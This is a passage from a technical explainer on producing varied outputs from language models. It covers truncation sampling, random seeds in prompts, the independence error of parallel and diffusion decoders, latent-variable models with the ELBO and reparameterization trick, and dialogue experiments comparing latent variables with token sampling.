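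Top-k and nucleus sampling cut off the tail instead. Holtzman and colleagues compared the methods on 5,000 texts of up to 200 tokens from GPT-2 Large. Perplexity in the table measures how unpredictable the text is to the model. A value of 12 means the model is as uncertain on average as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens. A text counts as repetitive if it ends with the same phrase at least three times in a row. HUSE combines human ratings with the model's probabilities to measure how hard it is to tell the texts from human ones, and higher is better.

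| Text | Perplexity | Self-BLEU | Repetitive (%) | HUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 12.38 | 0.31 | 0.28 | – |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 0.50 | 73.66 | – |
| Beam search, beam of 16 | 1.48 | 0.44 | 28.94 | – |
| Plain sampling | 22.73 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 10.25 | 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.88 | 0.39 | 0.78 | 0.19 |
| Top-k, k = 640 | 13.82 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.94 |
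| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.97 |

Plain sampling was slightly more varied than human text, but much less predictable. Top-k sampling with $k = 40$ was less varied and more predictable than human text. A fixed $k$ suits some contexts better than others. A $k$ of 40 removes most of the hundreds of reasonable tokens after "My favourite film is", but after "The capital of France is" it keeps 39 poor ones and slightly raises their probability. Nucleus sampling adapts by keeping few tokens when the model's distribution is concentrated and many when it is spread out.

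Nucleus sampling came closest to human text overall, although its lead over top-k with a large $k$ was small. Both methods give most tokens a probability of exactly zero, which pushed their HUSE scores to nearly 0, so Holtzman and colleagues mixed back in 10% of the original distribution before scoring.

Those zeros mean that truncation rules out some texts that plain sampling could produce. If nucleus sampling discarded 5% of the probability at every step, it could produce only about one in 28,500 of the 200-token texts that plain sampling produces. Some of the excluded texts are good ones with a rare word in them. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, prove that a high enough threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has nonzero probability in the true distribution. They also found a way to keep some of the tokens below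 the threshold, using known limits of the network's output layer. Measured by self-BLEU, though, nucleus sampling loses only a little variety (0.32, against 0.31 for human text).

For GPT-2 in 2019, sampling was good enough if the decoder removed the tail of unlikely tokens. A latent variable doesn't remove the tail by itself, since a model that draws $z$ and then samples tokens can still sample unlikely ones. The latent variable would help if $z$ provided enough variety for the decoder to take the most probable token every time.

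### Random letters in the prompt

Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, using small tasks in which a good output depends on a random choice made before the first token. They compare this to writing a joke such as "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers.", where the writer needs to have the punchline before writing the question.

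In the sibling task, a graph hidden from the model has 5 parents with 500 children each. A valid output names two children of the same parent, followed by the parent. The model trains on 50,000 of the roughly 1.25 million valid triples and has to produce new ones. In the triangle task, the hidden graph has 999 points, and a valid output lists three edges that form a triangle. The training data contain single edges as well as some of the triangles.

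The algorithmic-creativity score for a set of outputs $T$ is

$$\frac{\text{number of different outputs in } T \text{ that are valid and not in the training data}}{\text{number of outputs in } T}$$

In one worked example, eight outputs include three invalid ones, two copies of training examples and one repeat. The other two count, so the score is 2/8.

Nagarajan and colleagues expected ordinary next-token training to do badly. The parent comes after two of its children, so it is easy to predict from them, and training does little to teach the model to choose a parent first. The model instead has to learn which children go together, and there are about 1.25 million such pairs but only 2,500 links between parents and children. The chain rule still holds, so the model could learn the right distribution, but it would need far more data. Nagarajan and colleagues describe their result as one about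 data inefficiency.

They compared this with multi-token training, in which the model also learns to predict the whole output at once from the prompt and some dummy tokens, so it can't read off the parent from the children. Multi-token training raised the score of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma v1 nearly fivefold on both tasks. With an 86-million-parameter GPT-2 model, the gains were much smaller or absent. A diffusion model of similar size, which fills in a masked text over many steps, scored up to five times higher than GPT-2 with next-token training.

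Part of the gain from multi-token training is in originality rather than variety. On the sibling task, GPT-2 produced more distinct valid triples with next-token training than with multi-token training at every stage, but too many of them were copied from the training data. Putting the parent first in each triple helped next-token training, as expected, but the results still fell far short of multi-token training on the original order.

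Another of their experiments, seed-conditioning, is closer to using a latent variable. Each training example starts with a string of random letters, ten by default, unrelated to the rest of the example. The model then gets a new random string for each output it generates. The outputs vary even with greedy decoding, where the string is the only source of randomness. Longer strings gave higher scores.

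Gemma scored higher with these seeds than with any form of temperature sampling. Without seeds, it had almost no algorithmic creativity even when sampling, because its outputs had collapsed. This baseline is oddly weak for a model trained on thousands of different outputs, and may reflect a problem with the fine-tuning. With GPT-2, seeds gave an advantage on the sibling and triangle tasks when top-k sampling limited each draw to the 50 most likely tokens, but not when sampling could use the whole vocabulary.

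Nagarajan and colleagues do not know why meaningless letters work as seeds. They suggest that a seed may let the model work out one idea at a time instead of tracking many and averaging over them at each token. When given the seeds they had trained with, multi-token models reproduced the training examples exactly, so a seed can act as a label for one example. That explains why the model uses the seed in training, but not why a new seed leads to a new valid output.

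*PRISM* (2026) does something similar by adding Gaussian noise to the vectors of special tokens in the prompt. It argues that a model can use the noise to select one of several valid answers without raising its expected loss, but this is false if the noise is independent of the answer. Suppose a question has two equally common answers. A model that ignores the noise and gives each answer 50% has a loss of 1 bit. A model that uses the noise to pick an answer and give it 90% has a loss of 0.15 bits when that answer is correct and 3.32 bits when the other is, which averages 1.74 bits. Using the noise lowers the training loss only if particular noise is paired with particular answers, as in seed-conditioning.

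Success on graph puzzles is also weak evidence that a method will work on ordinary text. When Nagarajan and colleagues trained GPT models to summarize news articles, seeds had no effect on variety, perhaps because summaries leave too little freedom. Seeds did not help their diffusion model either. The method also needs special training, whereas temperature works with any model. *Noise Your Prompt* (2026) reports that adding noise to the prompts of small diffusion models improved accuracy and variety on puzzles and the quality of summaries, but not the quality of open-ended dialogue.

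### Where the objection fails

The chain-rule objection assumes that each token depends on the ones before it. It fails for decoders that drop this dependence to generate several tokens at once and run faster.

Gu and colleagues built a translation system that first settles the length of the output and then produces every word in parallel:

$$p(Y \mid X) = p(n \mid X) \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid X)$$

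A non-autoregressive model predicts each token without conditioning on the earlier tokens $y_{<t}$. Gu and colleagues compare this to a panel of translators who each supply one word without consulting the others. "Thank you" can be "Danke schön" or "Vielen Dank" in German. If both are equally common in the training data, the best the model can do is give "Danke" and "Vielen" a probability of one half each as the first word, and "schön" and "Dank" one half each as the second. Sampling then produces "Danke Dank" or "Vielen schön" half the time, and more data or a larger network would not fix this.

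*Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) includes a lemma on the size of this error. The KL divergence from the true distribution $P$ to the model's independent predictions $q_i$ is

$$\underbrace{\sum_i H(y_i) - H(y_1, \dots, y_n)}_{\text{total correlation}} + \sum_i \mathrm{KL}(P_i \,\|\, q_i)$$

where $P_i$ is the true distribution of token $i$ alone. Better training can bring the second sum down to zero, but the total correlation remains. In the German example, each word has an entropy of 1 bit and so does the pair, so the total correlation is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit.

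A latent variable solves this. Let $z$ be a fair coin flip, with "Danke schön" for heads and "Vielen Dank" for tails. Once $z$ is known, the decoder can choose each word independently without mixing the two phrases. A latent variable therefore does add expressive power to a parallel decoder.

Gu and colleagues used fertility, the number of German words that each English word produces, as their latent variable. This solves only part of the problem, since "Danke schön" and "Vielen Dank" have the same fertilities. They therefore also had an ordinary autoregressive model translate the training data, and trained the parallel model on those translations, which are more consistent. Training on the translations added about 5 BLEU points and fertilities added another 2 (or 4 without the translations), so much of the improvement came from removing variety from the training data. The final system scored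 26.5 BLEU on an English-German development set, against 29.7 for the autoregressive model with beam search, and took 39 milliseconds per sentence instead of 607.

The same fault has returned in diffusion language models. A common type, the masked diffusion model, starts with a fully masked text, predicts all the missing tokens, keeps some of the predictions and repeats. It samples the tokens it keeps in the same step independently of each other. *Breaking the Factorization Barrier in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that combines "San Diego" and "New York" into "San York". The same network gets the names right when it fills in one token at a time.

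Zhang, Schwing and Zhao (2025), in *Variational Masked Diffusion Models*, measured the effect on pairs of digits in which the second is always one more than the first, with 0 after 9. Only 10 of the 100 possible pairs are valid. When a standard diffusion model wrote both digits at once, it produced a valid pair 10.2% of the time, no better than guessing. Its KL divergence from the true distribution was 2.3, close to the total correlation of $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$. Adding a latent variable raised the share of valid pairs to 93.2% and lowered the divergence to 0.08. The standard model, without a latent variable, produced a valid pair 99.97% of the time when it wrote one digit at a time.

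A decoder can also reduce the damage by choosing which tokens to fix together. LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, normally fixes the tokens it is most confident about. Nearby tokens usually depend on each other more than distant ones, so Tsui, Gu and Liu (2026), in *The Lattice of Transition Laws*, kept the tokens fixed in the same step at least six positions apart. This raised the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by 9.7 percentage points when it wrote 256 tokens in 8 steps. The gain was 5.3 points with 32 steps and disappeared from 64 steps on, when each step fixes only a few tokens. *DAPD* (2026) uses the model's attention to find tokens that are nearly independent.

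These methods need no retraining, but they only help the decoder avoid predicting dependent tokens together. *ParallelBench* (2025) describes the remaining error as a limit that even an optimally designed model cannot overcome. A latent variable avoids this limit because the tokens only have to be independent once $z$ is known. Several models from 2026 use one. *Coupling Models for One-Step Discrete Generation* (2026) draws one Gaussian $z$ for a whole text and keeps it fixed while the decoder fills in the tokens in one or a few steps. *Representation-based Masked Diffusion Model* (2026) also uses a single $z$ to keep simultaneous predictions consistent.

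The evidence on real text is weaker than on digits. Zhang, Schwing and Zhao describe their text results as on par with earlier work, and note that it is hard for one latent variable to capture the dependencies among many tokens. They also tried using a separate $z$ for each block of text. The model in *Rethinking the Roles of Diffusion and Decoding* (2026) generates eight latent states to plan the high-level content of a 1,024-token document, then writes eight blocks in parallel. Decoding within each block is autoregressive, so the choice of each word still depends on the words before it in that block. The model's texts had a perplexity of 22.8, against 24.0 for an earlier diffusion model that needed about 23 times as much computation.

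## How does a latent variable turn one input into many outputs?

A model with a latent variable writes in two steps. It first draws a value of $z$, which acts as a rough plan, and then writes an output that fits the plan. After "What did you do this weekend?", one value of $z$ might lead to a reply about decorating and another to a reply about football. The probability of an output is an average over all the plans:

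$$p(Y \mid X) = \int p(Y \mid X, z)\, p(z \mid X)\, dz$$

The prior, $p(z \mid X)$, is the probability of each plan given the input. The other factor, $p(Y \mid X, z)$, is the probability that the decoder writes $Y$ once it has the plan.

Suppose there are only two plans, "stayed in" and "went out", each with probability 0.5. The reply "We painted the kitchen" has a probability of 0.0018 under the first plan and 0.0002 under the second. Its overall probability is 0.5 × 0.0018 + 0.5 × 0.0002 = 0.001, the same as in the earlier weekend example.

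Two plans are too few to help a greedy decoder, because "Not much" could be the most probable reply under both. But if $z$ specifies a particular activity, the kitchen reply might have a probability of 0.3 when that activity is decorating, making it the most probable reply for that plan. Greedy decoding then gives different replies for different draws of $z$. "Not much" can keep its overall probability of 4% if it is the reply for one draw in 25.

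### Why the integral is out of reach

In real models, $z$ is usually a long vector. *Learning Discourse-level Diversity for Neural Dialog Models using Conditional Variational Autoencoders* (Zhao, Zhao and Eskenazi, 2017) used a vector of 200 numbers. Trying just ten values for each number would take $10^{200}$ runs of the decoder. Averaging over random draws from the prior is no easier in practice, because nearly all the draws would suit some other reply and give the reply in the training data a probability close to zero.

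Training would be easier if the model knew which plans could have led to the reply. Bayes' theorem gives their probabilities, known as the true posterior:

$$p(z \mid X, Y) = \frac{p(Y \mid X, z)\, p(z \mid X)}{p(Y \mid X)}$$

For the kitchen reply, the posterior probability of "stayed in" is 0.5 × 0.0018 / 0.001 = 0.9. The denominator is the same integral, so solving either problem would solve the other, as *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) explains.

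### Deriving the ELBO

Variational training replaces the true posterior with an approximate one, $q(z \mid X, Y)$, which a network computes from the input and the target output. The KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log \frac{q(z)}{p(z)}\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_q$ is the average over values of $z$ drawn from $q$. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Swapping $q$ and $p$ generally changes its value.

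The derivation starts from $\log p(Y \mid X)$. This doesn't depend on $z$, so averaging it over $q$ changes nothing. The next line rearranges Bayes' theorem, and the last multiplies and divides by $q$:

$$\begin{aligned}
\log p(Y \mid X) &= \mathbb{E}_q[\log p(Y \mid X)] \\
&= \mathbb{E}_q\left[\log \frac{p(Y \mid X, z)\, p(z \mid X)}{p(z \mid X, Y)}\right] \\
&= \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q\left[\log \frac{p(Y \mid X, z)\, p(z \mid X)}{q(z \mid X, Y)}\right]}_{\text{ELBO}} + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid X, Y) \,\|\, p(z \mid X, Y)\big)
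\end{aligned}$$

The final KL term involves the unknown true posterior, but it can't be negative. The first term is therefore a lower bound on the log-likelihood, called the evidence lower bound or ELBO. Splitting its logarithm gives the usual training objective:

$$\text{ELBO} = \mathbb{E}_q[\log p(Y \mid X, z)] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid X, Y) \,\|\, p(z \mid X)\big)$$

The first part, the reconstruction term, is high when plans drawn from $q$ make the target output probable. The second part penalizes $q$ for moving away from the prior. In the example with two plans, the log-likelihood of the kitchen reply is $\ln 0.001 = -6.91$, and the ELBO depends on how much probability $q$ gives to "stayed in":

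| q("stayed in") | Reconstruction | KL from the prior | ELBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −7.42 | 0 | −7.42 |
| 0.9 | −6.54 | 0.37 | −6.91 |
| 0.99 | −6.34 | 0.64 | −6.98 |

The bound is exact at 0.9, the true posterior. Going to 0.99 improves reconstruction but costs more in KL than it gains.

According to the textbook *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026), maximizing the ELBO both raises the likelihood and brings $q$ closer to the true posterior. These are the aims, but an increase in the ELBO doesn't show which of the two has happened. Between the first two rows of the table, the ELBO rises by 0.51 while the model's probability for the reply stays at 0.001.

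### Getting a gradient through a random draw

The ELBO needs three networks. The prior network computes $p(z \mid X)$ from the input, the recognition network computes $q(z \mid X, Y)$ from the input and the target, and the decoder computes $p(Y \mid X, z)$. Together they form a conditional variational autoencoder, or CVAE. In Zhao and colleagues' version, the prior and recognition networks each output the means and variances of a Gaussian distribution.

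Training has to adjust the recognition network's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, but $z$ is a random draw from the distribution they define. If the computer simply draws $z = 1.0$, it has no way to tell how $z$ would have changed with a slightly larger $\mu$. The solution is the reparameterization trick. Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, draw noise $\epsilon$ from a fixed standard normal distribution and compute

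$$z = \mu + \sigma\epsilon$$

For example, let $\mu = 1.2$, $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\epsilon = -0.4$, so that $z = \mu + \sigma\epsilon = 1.0$. Suppose the loss is $(z-2)^2$. Its gradient with respect to $z$ is $2(1.0 - 2) = -2$. Since $z$ moves one for one with $\mu$, the gradient for $\mu$ is also $-2$. The gradient for $\sigma$ is $-2 \times -0.4 = 0.8$. A gradient descent step with a learning rate of 0.1 changes $\mu$ to 1.4 and $\sigma$ to 0.42, and lowers the expected loss, $(\mu - 2)^2 + \sigma^2$, from 0.89 to 0.54.

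A single draw gives a noisy gradient (the exact gradients here are −1.6 and 1.0), but the errors average out. An alternative to the reparameterization trick multiplies each draw's loss by the slope of $\log q(z)$. This is also right on average, but Kingma and Welling considered it too noisy to be practical. In this example, it would need about 14 times as many draws to estimate the gradient for $\mu$ equally well. *A practical tutorial on Variational Bayes* (2021) reports that as few as five draws can be enough with the reparameterization trick, compared with hundreds for the alternative, even when a correction reduces the alternative's noise. Kingma and Welling used one draw per example, in batches of 100 examples.

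The KL term can usually be computed without draws. For a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, it is $\frac{1}{2}(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2)$, which equals 1.04 for the values above before the step.

### Training and generation

For each training pair of an input $X$ and an output $Y$, a CVAE goes through these steps:

1. The recognition network reads $X$ and $Y$ and outputs $\mu$ and $\sigma$.
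2. The computer draws $\epsilon$ and sets $z = \mu + \sigma\epsilon$.
3. The decoder computes $\log p(Y \mid X, z)$.
4. The prior network reads only $X$ and outputs its own mean and standard deviation, which give the KL term.
5. An optimizer adjusts all three networks to raise the ELBO.

Generation is shorter, because there is no $Y$ to read:

1. The prior network reads $X$ and outputs a mean and standard deviation.
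2. The computer draws $z$ from that distribution.
3. The decoder writes an output, using greedy decoding, beam search or sampling.
4. For another output, the process repeats from step 2.

The decoder therefore trains on values of $z$ from the recognition network, which receives the target output, but at generation time it uses values from the prior, which doesn't. Only the KL term keeps the two distributions similar. If they differ, the decoder receives values unlike those it trained on, as *Coupling Models for One-Step Discrete Generation* points out.

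Fleuret's Free Transformer is a partial exception. It also runs its encoder, which serves as the recognition network, on the prompt, so that the values of $z$ there fit the prompt's text. It draws $z$ from the prior only for the new tokens.

### Designs for z

Latent-variable models differ mainly in how many values of $z$ they draw for each output and which values $z$ can take. These choices affect what kind of variation $z$ can represent and how training obtains a gradient.

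| Design | Variation it suits | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| One Gaussian z per output | Topic, sentiment, intention | Reparameterization |
| One z per token | Word choice, and positions within the text | Reparameterization if Gaussian, an approximation if discrete |
| One discrete z (mixture of experts) | A few distinct styles | Exact sum over the values of z |
| Gaussian z with a mixture prior | Separate groups of outputs, with variation inside each | Reparameterization, with an approximate KL term |

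Serban and colleagues drew one Gaussian variable $z$ for each turn in a dialogue and expected it to represent choices such as topic or sentiment, though the training objective doesn't require this. They also multiplied the variances of the prior and approximate posterior by 0.1, because large variances made the gradients unreliable early in training.

**One z per token.** Le and colleagues draw a new $z$ before each word to represent the intention and mood behind it. Each draw also updates the model's memory, so it affects later words. Fleuret uses a 16-bit code per token, with all 65,536 values equally likely under the prior. His encoder reads the whole text, so the codes can also hold global information. A discrete code can't change by a small amount, which rules out the reparameterization trick. Fleuret's model instead makes its predictions with the drawn code and computes the gradient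 using the codes' probabilities.

**Mixture of experts.** In Shen and colleagues' translation model, $z$ is a number from 1 to $K$, and each value stands for an "expert" with its own style. The integral becomes a sum of $K$ terms, so the model needs neither a recognition network nor an ELBO. The gradient is

$$\nabla \log p(Y \mid X) = \sum_{z=1}^{K} p(z \mid X, Y)\, \nabla \log p(Y, z \mid X)$$

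Each training example is weighted for each expert by that expert's posterior probability, so in the weekend example, the "stayed in" expert would get 90% of the weight for the kitchen example. A "hard" variant assigns the whole example to the most probable expert, which makes the experts differ more. With greedy decoding, the model can produce at most $K$ outputs per input, one from each expert.

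Running every expert on every example also takes a lot of memory, so *Sequence to Sequence Mixture Model for Diverse Machine Translation* (2018) computes the posterior and samples from it to estimate the gradient. A short sequence of discrete codes can take many more values than a single code. *Fast Decoding in Sequence Models using Discrete Latent Variables* (2018) predicts such a sequence from the source sentence, then generates all the output words in parallel.

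**Mixture-of-Gaussians prior.** A prior with separate peaks may make it easier to learn distinct possibilities, such as whether a speaker is asking or answering. Le and colleagues argue that a prior with a single peak can't fully capture these, but in principle it can, since a decoder could treat every negative $z$ as a question and every positive $z$ as an answer. In *Diverse and Accurate Image Description Using a Variational Auto-Encoder*, Wang, Schwing and Lazebnik (2017) found that captions varied too little with a fixed Gaussian prior, and more with a prior built from components for different types of image content.

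Le and colleagues keep a single Gaussian for the approximate posterior, on the grounds that one peak should be enough to explain one known reply. This preserves the reparameterization trick, but the KL divergence from a Gaussian to a mixture has no exact formula. They replace it with

$$-\log \sum_{i=1}^{K} \pi_i\, e^{-\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_i)}$$

where $\pi_i$ is the weight of component $p_i$. Suppose there are two equally weighted components, and the posterior has a divergence of 0.1 from one and 8 from the other. The formula gives 0.79, so the posterior pays little for being far from the second component. The approximation is never smaller than the true KL divergence, so the objective is still a lower bound on the log-likelihood. Le and colleagues also tried a mixture prior in a model without external memory, but it failed to converge.

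### How z reaches the decoder

Zhao and colleagues use $z$ to set the decoder's initial state, so the decoder has to retain that information as it generates the output. Shen and colleagues similarly replace the start-of-sentence token with a vector for the chosen expert when their experts share a decoder. Le and colleagues instead supply the current $z$ with the previous word at every step, so the decoder doesn't have to retain it.

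Transformers can also receive $z$ through attention, in which each position compares its query with the keys of other positions and takes a weighted average of their values. Fleuret adds $z$ to the keys and values of one middle layer. The encoder can then share the earlier layers, which saves computation, and enough later layers remain to process $z$. *Interpretable Sentence Representation with Variational Autoencoders and Attention* (2023) treats several latent variables as if they were the tokens of a source sentence. *Learning Sparse Decision Trees via Transformer Variational Auto-Encoders* (2026) gives every decoder layer its own version of $z$.

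Bahuleyan (2018) argues in *Natural Language Generation with Neural Variational Models* that ordinary attention to the input can also let the decoder bypass $z$, and makes the attention output a random variable to prevent this.

### Checking that z makes a difference

Varied outputs don't prove that $z$ is doing anything, because the variety may come from sampling tokens. The total entropy splits into two parts:

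$$H(Y \mid X) = I(Y; z \mid X) + H(Y \mid X, z)$$

The first part, the mutual information, is the variety that comes from $z$. The second is the variety that remains once $z$ is known. In the earlier example, where a coin decides between "Danke schön" and "Vielen Dank", the full bit of entropy comes from $z$ if the decoder follows the coin. An autoregressive decoder that ignores the coin and samples its first word produces the same two phrases equally often, but none of the variety comes from $z$.

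Two experiments separate these cases. The first fixes $z$ and redraws the tokens, which shows how much variety comes from sampling tokens alone. The second fixes the decoding rule, usually to greedy decoding, and redraws $z$, so any differences must come from $z$. Zhao and colleagues generate their replies in the second way. Shen and colleagues decode greedily once for each expert. If the translations are good but nearly identical, the model is ignoring $z$, a failure called posterior collapse.

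Fleuret did the first check on his task in which a 64-character line contains a run of eight letters. He varied how much information each token's $z$ could carry without a penalty. At 1/64 of a bit per token, or about one bit per line, lines that shared the same $z$ had the run in different places. At 1/8 of a bit, or about eight bits per line, they had it in nearly the same place. Specifying one of the 57 possible starting points takes about 5.8 bits, which is more than the first allowance and less than the second. With a larger allowance, $z$ also encoded the random exclamation marks in the line. With the largest, it encoded the whole line, and generation went wrong.

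When a model has many latent variables, a check on the whole model can miss variables that do nothing. *Variational Neurons in Transformers for Language Modeling* (Ruffenach, 2026) puts Gaussian variables inside the layers of small Transformers and measures how often redrawing them changes the most probable next token. In one comparison, the rate was 33%, against 0% for a matching deterministic model. In another, two training runs had similar rates of 28% and 25%, but the second layer's KL term was 0.19 in the first run and 0.00002 in the second. That layer's variables therefore carried almost no information in the second run.

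## Did latent variables make dialogue replies more varied without making them worse?

In the dialogue experiments of 2016 to 2018, drawing a latent variable $z$ usually gave more varied replies than searching an ordinary network for its most probable reply. But sampling tokens from the ordinary network also gives more variety, so that comparison is weak evidence that $z$ itself helped. Only two of the four main studies compared $z$ with sampling. One found almost no difference in the number of acceptable replies, and the other found that replies generated with $z$ covered more of the things people might say, with slightly lower precision.

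### VHRED and its deterministic twin

Serban and colleagues built their latent-variable model, VHRED, on a deterministic one called HRED. In HRED, one recurrent network encodes each turn of the conversation as a vector, another summarizes those vectors, and a third writes the reply. VHRED also gives the third network a sample of the latent variable $z$. VHRED started from HRED's trained encoders, which makes the two easy to compare, but the comparison is imperfect because VHRED's encoders trained for longer and its training randomly dropped a quarter of the words from the decoder's input.

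HRED and VHRED were both trained on about 750,000 Twitter conversations. Crowdworkers compared VHRED with HRED, an LSTM (a common recurrent network without HRED's separate levels), and a retrieval system that returned existing replies. They saw a conversation with one reply from each of two models and chose the more appropriate reply, or neither. The "short" contexts had at least 20 tokens and the "long" ones at least 80. Every neural model used beam search with a beam of 5, and VHRED sampled its latent variable $z$ before the search.

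| Opponent | Short contexts (VHRED – opponent) | Long contexts (VHRED – opponent) |
|---|---|---|
| HRED | 42.0% – 31.9% | 41.5% – 29.4% |
| LSTM | 32.3% – 42.5% | 41.9% – 36.8% |
| Retrieval | 51.6% – 17.9% | 47.9% – 11.7% |

VHRED clearly beat HRED, but on short contexts it lost to the simpler LSTM by ten points. Serban and colleagues attribute this loss to the LSTM's generic replies, which suit many conversations, and to VHRED's longer replies, which had more room for mistakes. Their measurements only weakly support this explanation. They scored how rare the words in the replies were, and the average was 6.75 bits per word for the LSTM, 6.73 for HRED, 6.88 for VHRED and 8.10 for people. HRED was as generic as the LSTM by this measure, yet the crowdworkers preferred VHRED to HRED on short contexts, so something other than generic wording probably helped the LSTM.

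These word scores are also the main evidence that VHRED's replies were more varied, but they are indirect, because a model can use rarer words across many conversations and still give only one reply to each. Serban and colleagues did not measure how much the replies to a single conversation differed when they redrew $z$.

They also trained the models on technical-support chats about the Ubuntu operating system, but did not ask crowdworkers to judge the replies, since few would have had the expertise. VHRED again used slightly rarer words than HRED, but its replies were shorter (9.2 words against 11.1) and less similar to the human reply on three embedding measures. When the models wrote three turns in a row, VHRED's text was closer to the human text than HRED's.

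Serban and colleagues did not sample tokens from the deterministic models, because they considered it well known that sampling gives worse replies than beam search and expected the extra randomness to make the human evaluation too expensive. Their results suggest that adding $z$ to HRED improved its replies on Twitter, but without that comparison they can't show that $z$ is a better source of variety than token sampling.

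### Latent variable against temperature

Cao and Clark (2017), in *Latent Variable Dialogue Models and their Diversity*, compared a latent variable model with a deterministic one. They trained on about 731 million tokens of film subtitles and used a latent variable $z$ of 64 numbers, with the same standard normal prior for every message. The deterministic model produced "meaningless jumbles of words" when they sampled from it directly, so they lowered the temperature to 0.35. They also tried the deterministic model with beam search and with the first form of MMI, which penalizes common replies.

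On a list of 200 prompts, 35% of the replies from beam search were unique, compared with 62% for MMI, 76% for the latent-variable model and 78% for sampling. The latent variable therefore reduced repetition, but sampling at a lower temperature reduced it about as much.

In the human evaluation, the two systems with the most varied output generated five replies per prompt for 50 prompts. Twenty-five annotators per system counted how many of the five were appropriate.

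| | Latent variable | Sampling at temperature 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable replies out of 5 | 1.183 | 1.196 |
| Standard deviation | 0.402 | 0.577 |
| Unique replies | 76.4% | 73.6% |

The averages are nearly the same, and fewer than a quarter of the replies were acceptable in either case. The counts of unique replies were 191 and 184 out of 250. Cao and Clark emphasize the smaller standard deviation and conclude that the latent-variable model is more consistent, but they don't make clear whether they measured it across prompts or across annotators. If it is across annotators, it may partly reflect differences in how strict they were.

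The study also did not count how many replies were both acceptable and different from one another, which is the measure a one-to-many task needs. A system that gave the same good reply twice and three different bad ones would score 2 out of 5 for acceptability and have four unique replies, but only one good answer.

The sampling baseline could also have been stronger. Cao and Clark report the human test for only one temperature, and Holtzman and colleagues later found with GPT-2 that cutting off unlikely tokens works better than lowering the temperature. A better sampling method might have beaten the latent variable. However, Cao and Clark report that combining the two methods increased variety further, though they give no figures.

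They did show that $z$ had a strong effect on the replies. A standard normal vector of 64 numbers nearly always has a length close to $\sqrt{64} = 8$, so they rescaled $z$ to different lengths and drew five values for each prompt. At length 0, $z$ is always the same and so are the five replies, so at most 20% of all replies can be unique. The measured share was 7% at length 0, 63% at length 8 and 68% at length 12, after which it stopped rising. Replies from longer vectors were also less probable under the deterministic model, so going beyond the usual length added improbable replies but little variety.

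### Covering several reference replies

Zhao and colleagues tried to measure whether a model can produce the different kinds of reply that people would give, which an acceptability count doesn't show. They used the Switchboard corpus, about 2,400 recorded phone calls between strangers, to compare a deterministic encoder-decoder that sampled its tokens with a CVAE that sampled $z$ and then decoded greedily.

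For each context, a model generates $N$ replies $h_1, \dots, h_N$, which are compared with $M$ reference replies $r_1, \dots, r_M$ using a similarity score $s$ between 0 and 1:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j s(r_j, h_i) \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \max_i s(r_j, h_i)$$

Precision is high if each generated reply resembles some reference, and recall is high if each reference resembles some generated reply. Suppose the references are a statement, a question and a "yes", and the similarity $s$ is 1 when two replies are of the same kind and 0 otherwise. A model that generates three statements has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/3. A model that generates a statement, a "yes" and an apology scores 2/3 on both.

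Switchboard has only one real reply per context, so Zhao and colleagues collected others from similar moments in calls on the same topic. Two experts labelled some of these as appropriate or not, and a classifier trained on their labels filtered the rest, leaving an average of 6.69 extra reference replies per context. In cross-validation, the classifier agreed with the experts 71% of the time, which means many of the references may be poor replies.

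Zhao and colleagues built a second CVAE that learned to predict the reply's dialogue act, such as a statement, a question or a "yes" answer, and passed its prediction to the decoder.

| Measure | Sampling without z | CVAE | CVAE with dialogue acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 precision | 0.405 | 0.372 | 0.412 |
| BLEU-1 recall | 0.336 | 0.381 | 0.411 |
| BLEU-4 precision | 0.226 | 0.223 | 0.262 |
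| BLEU-4 recall | 0.215 | 0.248 | 0.272 |
| Dialogue-act precision | 0.736 | 0.704 | 0.721 |
| Dialogue-act recall | 0.514 | 0.604 | 0.598 |

The plain CVAE had higher recall than sampling and slightly lower precision. The rise in dialogue-act recall, from 0.514 to 0.604, is the best evidence from these early studies that $z$ can add a kind of variety that token sampling does not. This is consistent with Serban and colleagues' argument for making a random choice before generating the first word.

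However, raising the temperature also trades precision for recall, and Zhao and colleagues report the baseline at only one temperature. A higher temperature might have given the same recall for the same loss of precision. This is less likely for dialogue acts than for wording, since Tevet and Berant found that temperature mostly changes the form of a text. A fair test would compare the two methods over a range of temperatures.

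The version with dialogue acts improved both precision and recall on BLEU, but it also had labels that the baseline lacked. A deterministic network could have used the same labels by predicting the probability of each act, sampling one and generating a reply to match.

The benefit of $z$ depended on the context. Recall improved most where the references contained many different dialogue acts, while the plain CVAE lost the most precision where they contained few, so it sometimes added variety where few kinds of reply were appropriate. The version with dialogue acts seemed to adapt better. When one caller was telling a story about child care, three of its four replies were "uh-huh", "um-hum" and "yeah", the short responses a listener would be likely to give.

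Its replies to more open questions were varied but not always good. When asked whether there was much recycling in Georgia, it generated "pardon" and "yeah so", as well as longer statements about recycling. The baseline's samples included "I'm not sure" and "well I'm a graduate student and have two kids". Nobody rated the quality of either model's replies, so the study's only evidence on quality is how similar the replies were to the references.

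### VMED: a mixture prior at every word

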